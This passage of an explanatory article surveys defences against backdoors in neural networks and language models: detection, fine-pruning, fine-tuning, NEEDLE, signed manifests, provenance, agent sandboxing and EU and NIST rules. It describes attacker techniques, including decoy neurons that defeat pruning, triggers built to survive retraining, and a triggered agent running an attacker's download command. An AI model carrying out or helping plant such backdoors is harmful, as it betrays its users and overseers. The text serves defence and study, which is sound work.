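The translation has to account for the later layers, which can change a direction before it reaches the output. Suppose the output layer represents "table" as (1, 0) and "whale" as (0, 1), and the later layers swap the two numbers. A change that writes (1, 0) in a middle layer then arrives at the output as (0, 1). Reading the change directly would give "table", but it actually makes "whale" more likely. The researchers correct for this with the J++-lens, a tool that estimates the average effect of all the later layers.

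The tests covered 12 settings. Six came from five backdoors, because the harmful-compliance backdoor was trained in two ways. The other six were versions with additional training to leave no trace on prompts without the trigger. In 11 of the 12 settings, the method's ten highest-ranked tokens included one that named the backdoor's behaviour.

That is a good result, but it isn't a detection rate, because the researchers knew the payload and used it to choose in advance which tokens to look for. An examiner would have to pick out "whale" from lists that also contain unrelated tokens, without knowing that whales mattered. The task would be harder still with a payload such as compliance with harmful requests, which no single word describes.

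Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a control model for each backdoor on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. The controls showed that two apparent successes were not real detections. In one, a method that searches the weight changes for the trigger ranked it first or second for some backdoors, but just as high in the controls. The method had found a phrase the model had learned to recognise, whether or not the phrase did any harm. Khilar guarded against part of this problem by training the model on harmless decoy phrases alongside the trigger and counting it as a failure if her method chose a decoy.

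Other methods in the comparison look at the two models' activations or output probabilities on ordinary text. Comparing output probabilities worked as well as any other method on the unmodified backdoors. But it relies on the backdoor having some effect on text without the trigger, and it did much worse on versions trained to have none. Comparing weights was mostly unaffected by that training, but its results depend on how the model stores its numbers and which weights the examiner reads. It can therefore miss backdoors that the other methods find, and no single method worked against both kinds of evasion.

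An examiner can cover more of these blind spots by using several methods, but each one adds false alarms. If five methods each independently flag 5% of clean models, together they would flag about 23%. The extra alarms are easier to handle when a method produces a possible trigger, because the examiner can try it on the model and see whether the behaviour changes.

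## Can a backdoor be removed, blocked or contained?

An owner who suspects that a checkpoint has a backdoor can go back to a trusted copy, if they have one. Removal methods are for owners who have no such copy, or who can't tell whether their model has a backdoor.

### Deleting idle neurons

The poisoned traffic-sign network had neurons that were active only when the trigger was in the picture. In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) tried to disable backdoors by deleting such neurons. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can look for neurons that are inactive on clean inputs. The team ran clean inputs through a network, recorded the average activation of each neuron in the last layer of image filters, and deleted neurons one at a time, starting with the least active. They stopped when accuracy had fallen by about 4%.

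Deleting the first neurons had no effect on how the network handled clean or triggered inputs. The next deletions removed neurons that responded to the trigger. Attack success then dropped sharply while accuracy hardly changed, but only after 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons had been deleted.

An attacker who expects pruning can get around it by training a clean network, removing its idle neurons, planting the backdoor in the busy ones, and then putting the idle ones back as decoys. Pruning then removes the decoys before it reaches the backdoor. On a face-recognition network, this attack kept working until pruning had pushed accuracy on clean inputs below 23%.

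Fine-tuning on clean data has the opposite weakness. It leaves neurons that activate only on the trigger mostly unchanged, but changes the neurons active on clean data, which the decoy attack has to use. Fine-pruning therefore deletes the neurons that are inactive on clean data, then fine-tunes the network.

| Network and trigger | Attack success, no defence | Pruning alone | Fine-tuning alone | Fine-pruning | Clean accuracy before and after fine-pruning |
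|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, sunglasses | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 97.8%, 97.8% |
| Spoken digits, a noise | 77% | 13% | 43.5% | 2% | 99.0%, 98.8% |
| Traffic signs, a sticky note | 99% | 35% | 92.1% | 28.8% | 84.9%, 87.3% |

Fine-pruning lowered the decoy attack's success rate to zero on the first two networks and to 36.6% on the third, which recognized traffic signs. The traffic-sign figures are higher partly because that test counted any wrong answer as a success. The fine-tuning took a few minutes. All three were convolutional networks with ReLU neurons, which are very different from language models.

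### Pruning a language model

Lazarus rewrites neurons that matter little for processing ordinary text, which are the kind that fine-pruning targets. *Lazare, veni foras* calls fine-pruning the most closely related defence, but doesn't claim that it would remove the payload. It might, because the attacker trains the edited neurons to stay inactive on ordinary text, and they should therefore rank low on activation. Deleting just one would probably break the command, since each later neuron activates only after the tokens before it.

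Many pruning methods delete the smallest weights. A Lazarus neuron tends to need large outgoing weights to force its token, so this kind of pruning could delete thousands of harmless weights and leave the backdoor intact.

Tests of pruning so far are not encouraging. After Tanveer pruned 1% of his edited Phi-2 model, it still produced the attacker's marker, although 1% is a mild test. *ToxScreen* (2026) compares five ways of pruning backdoored language models, removing up to 90% of the part being pruned. Deleting individual weights across the whole model cut attack success to about 2%, but the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, fell to about 0.30. Guessing scores 0.25, so the model had lost most of the knowledge that MMLU measures. Removing whole components worked better against backdoors that stop a model from refusing harmful requests.

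Quantisation, which rounds weights to save memory, might also disrupt a backdoor. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) compares it with other defences, rounding each weight to 4 bits, which allow only 16 different values. This is unlikely to disable a trigger neuron with large weights. Suppose a stealth-attack neuron has weights of 0.62 and 0.78, the trigger's representation is (0.62, 0.78), and the threshold is 0.9. Rounding the weights to 0.6 and 0.8 changes the trigger's score from 0.993 to 0.996, so the neuron still fires. Rounding is more likely to disrupt a backdoor that depends on tiny changes to many weights.

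Whether fine-tuning removes a backdoor depends on how the attacker planted it. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025), fine-tuning on clean data erased a simple poisoned trigger from a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights and almost erased it from a small Llama model. A variant of the same attack kept up to 91% of its effect in a Qwen model with 0.5 billion weights. Backdoors planted with BadEdit, which edits a model's weights directly, lasted better than those planted by simple poisoning, but worked only 48% to 54% of the time.

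Attackers can also design a backdoor from the start to survive later training, as *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) discusses. One method, P-Trojan, picks a trigger so that learning the backdoor shifts the model's weights in the same direction as ordinary training. Later clean training then tends to reinforce the backdoor. In 2025 tests, the attack kept nearly all its effect on every model.

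A defence that works against one attack may fail against another. In their survey of fine-tuning security, Li and colleagues tested defences against attacks from other stages of a model's life and found that a defence designed for one stage rarely worked at another. Fine-tuning or pruning a suspect model makes it more likely that any backdoor is gone, but the owner has no good way to tell how much more likely.

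### When somebody has found the trigger

A backdoor is easier to remove when the model's owner knows the trigger. The owner can put it into ordinary prompts and fine-tune the model to answer them normally. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) proposes a method that needs no training, reference model or poisoned data. The method finds a direction associated with the backdoor by subtracting the average latent representation without the trigger from the average with it, much as activation steering does. It then edits the weights so that the layers no longer write anything in that direction.

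Doing only this made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests, because the backdoor direction overlapped with directions involved in refusing them. NEEDLE therefore keeps the refusal part fixed. In this invented example, the first number in a representation stands for refusal, the backdoor direction is (0.6, 0.8), and a neuron's outgoing weights are (2, 1).

| Edit | Outgoing weights | Written along the backdoor direction | Written along the refusal direction |
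|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| Remove the backdoor direction | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 | 0.8 |
| Remove it and protect refusal | (2, −1.5) | 0 | 2 |

In practice, NEEDLE protects four refusal directions, because most of the overlap lay outside the main one. Kim and colleagues report that attacks succeeded less often on average against NEEDLE than against the other defences they compared, and that a backdoor that inserts malicious code never succeeded against it. NEEDLE also changed the model's ordinary predictions the least.

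The work is still under peer review, and all the backdoors came from poisoned training data. The method edits layers 12 to 34. One of the models was a version of Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers, so the method would not edit that model's last layer, where Lazarus puts its neurons.

### Removal without looking

Goldwasser, Shafer and two colleagues compare removing a backdoor without detecting it to washing one's hands, an analogy they credit to Or Zamir. Washing removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

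Their example is a program that adds and subtracts numbers but is wrong on 15% of inputs. Someone who wants 7 + 5 picks a random number, say 3, and has the program compute 7 + 3 and 5 − 3, then add the two answers, 10 and 2. A malicious error on "7 + 5" no longer matters, because the program never receives that input. Each attempt uses the program three times, so if the errors are independent, at least one of the three answers is wrong about 39% of the time. But after 201 attempts with fresh random numbers, the majority answer would be wrong less than 0.1% of the time.

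The same idea protects a model that is accurate on most inputs but corrupt on a few chosen by an attacker. It requires no access to the weights and works even if the backdoor is cryptographically undetectable. It is also stronger than averaging over noisy copies of an input, because an attacker can make the average wrong by corrupting every input near the chosen one.

The method works only when the correct answers follow a simple pattern, such as a linear formula, a polynomial or a shallow decision tree. Addition has a rule that lets the user recombine the pieces, but nobody has such a rule for summarising a contract or writing a program, so the method has no practical use for language models yet. The researchers call their evidence preliminary.

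### What a signature proves

Since removal is so uncertain, it makes sense to stop altered checkpoints from reaching users in the first place. A developer and a customer can check that nobody has changed a model between them as follows:

1. The developer runs each file through a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into a 256-bit code. Nobody knows a feasible way to make a second file with the same code.
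2. The developer lists the codes in a document called a manifest and signs it with a secret key.
3. The customer's software computes the codes again from the downloaded files and compares them with the manifest.
4. The software checks the signature with the developer's public key, which the customer must get from a source they trust.

The signature matters because an intruder who can replace a checkpoint can often replace the hash published beside it. Tanveer points out that a hash supplied with a malicious file is no evidence that the model is safe. The manifest also has to cover the chat template and any loading code.

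If every check passes, the customer has the files that the key holder signed, but the model could already have had a backdoor when it was signed. A model trained on a poisoned document, or edited by an employee before release, would still get a valid signature. Ordinary software has had this problem too. Tanveer compares model tampering with the 2024 attack on xz-utils, a compression tool used across Linux systems. The attacker spent about two years on social engineering, became a trusted maintainer, and could then publish the compromised versions as official releases.

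A signature also has to come from the right party. PoisonGPT could have carried a valid signature from "EleuterAI", and anyone who didn't notice the missing "h" in EleutherAI would have accepted it.

Many people download a copy that somebody else has fine-tuned, merged with another model or rounded to save memory, instead of the original release. Each of these changes alters the hash, so the developer's signature no longer applies. Zeng and colleagues recommend signed provenance records, which document where a model came from, its earlier versions and any later fine-tuning. They mention two schemes, AIBOM and C2PA. C2PA began as a way to authenticate photographs and other media, and now also covers models, datasets and software. An examiner can also use a provenance record to identify which base model to compare the checkpoint with, but the record is only as trustworthy as the people who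 signed it.

Checking a model only on arrival doesn't protect it from an intruder who alters the stored copy later. Zeng and colleagues therefore want further integrity checks after delivery. Hashing the file again would reveal that change, but not a Rowhammer attack, which alters the weights in memory.

### Who can change a checkpoint, and in what format

Within a company, the main safeguard against a dishonest employee or a stolen account is to separate duties. An engineer who can write to the weight store shouldn't also be able to approve a release or use the signing key. A second person, or an automated system that the engineer doesn't control, compares the checkpoint with the output of the recorded training run and signs it only if they match. An attacker then needs two accounts instead of one. This slows down releases, and it doesn't protect against poisoned training data, because a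 checkpoint trained on that data still matches the output of the recorded run.

Safer file formats protect against code hidden in pickle files. Safetensors, a format from Hugging Face, stores only numbers and their labels. It does not protect against altered weights or a malicious loading script.

Hosting companies have done more about malicious code than about malicious weights. Microsoft offers malware scanning for prominent models in Foundry, its platform for building AI applications. According to *Microsoft научилась прятать бэкдор в 10 нейронах*, Microsoft also checks where Foundry models come from, scans containers and admits only trusted publishers. In November 2026, the company was still developing cryptographic signatures for models and automatic analysis of their weights.

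### Containing an agent

If a backdoor gets through anyway, the owner can still limit what it does. Suppose a triggered agent writes a command to download a program from the attacker's server and run it. At that point the command is only text. Tanveer stresses that the surrounding software may still reject it, and there are several places where it could:

- The harness checks whether the agent has permission to run this kind of command.
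- If the command counts as high-impact, the harness waits for a person to approve it.
- The command runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment without the user's passwords or private files.
- The network lets the sandbox contact only approved addresses, so the download fails.
- A log records the attempt, ideally somewhere the agent can't edit.

The owner may learn from the log that there is a backdoor, although the log doesn't prevent anything. The log might also reveal the trigger, which would make the backdoor much easier to remove.

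Each control makes the agent less useful. Without internet access, a programming agent can't read online documentation or install a package that the owner hasn't already approved. Without passwords, it can't deploy the program it has just repaired. Requiring human approval removes much of the reason for having an agent that works unattended. If an agent issues 400 commands overnight and a person takes 15 seconds to check each one, the checking takes 100 minutes, spread over the whole night. If only 20 commands need approval, checking takes five minutes, but it stops the attack only if the attacker's command is one of the 20 and the person recognises it as malicious. Developers often install software by downloading a script and running it, so a malicious command that does the same can look routine.

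Blocking the network doesn't stop a command that deletes files, though a sandbox and a backup limit the loss. The hardest payload to contain is one hidden in the work the user asked for. AISLE's backdoored models put the payload into their answers to requests for changes to the Linux kernel. Such code is supposed to leave the sandbox, so only a code review would stop the payload, and a reviewer might miss a well-hidden flaw.

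Containment still has an advantage over every kind of scanning because it doesn't depend on knowing the trigger or how the attacker planted the backdoor. It also limits the damage from prompt injection and ordinary mistakes, so an owner has reason to use it even if weight backdoors turn out to be rare.

### The advice that came with Lazarus

*Lazare, veni foras* gives separate recommendations to those who distribute models and those who use them. Hubs and vendors should have capable AI agents audit the weights of every model they ship or host, and compare each fine-tuned or rounded copy with its declared base. They should test agent platforms against backdoored models as well as prompt injection. A model's download page should show where the model came from and whether it has passed an audit, and warn that passing is no guarantee.

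Companies and individual users should prefer official releases and ask vendors for the base model, a list of modifications and the audit evidence. They shouldn't take popularity as a sign of safety, given how popular the fake OpenAI release was. Users should also limit an agent's permissions, log its actions and approve the important ones. Help Net Security, citing Microsoft's guidance, adds that companies should compare the model with its base model again after every update.

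Kevin Kirkwood of Exabeam objected to the advice about AI auditors, telling ITPro that Microsoft's article gave no operational detection rates, false-positive rates or costs. The research paper does include detection rates, but only for the researchers' own edits. The advice to limit permissions is easier to defend because it doesn't depend on the scanner's accuracy.

The table matches the main measures to the attacks they can stop.

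| Measure | Route it can stop | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Number-only file format | Code hidden in a model file | Altered weights, separate scripts |
| Signed manifest of all files | Changes after signing | Poisoned training, edits before signing, a stolen key |
| Separation of duties | One insider or stolen account | Poisoned training, two people working together |
| Comparison with the base model | Edits to a few neurons | Some poisoned fine-tuning, a backdoor already in the base |
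| Fine-pruning | Some poisoned image classifiers | Untested on Lazarus |
| Sandbox and network limits | Harmful commands from an agent | False answers, flawed code |

None of the first five would stop a malicious chip that completes the backdoor while the model runs.

### What the rules require

Two provisions of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, deal directly with tampering. Article 15 covers high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, and will bind their providers once the Act's high-risk rules take effect. These systems must resist attempts by unauthorised outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, they must also have technical measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoning of the training data or of pre-trained components.

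Article 55 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those the Act classes as posing systemic risk, to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act's explanatory text suggests securing the weights as one way to do this, but that text creates no duties of its own. Neither article requires a developer to sign a checkpoint, publish its hash or compare it with a reference model.

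Guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology is more specific but voluntary. Its 2024 profile on secure development of generative AI, Special Publication 800-218A, recommends protecting weights from unauthorised access and modification, and monitoring their integrity continuously. It suggests measures such as hashes, digital signatures and requiring more than one person to authorise access. A company that followed this guidance would have much of the protection this section describes against tampering after training, but would still need other defences against poisoned data.
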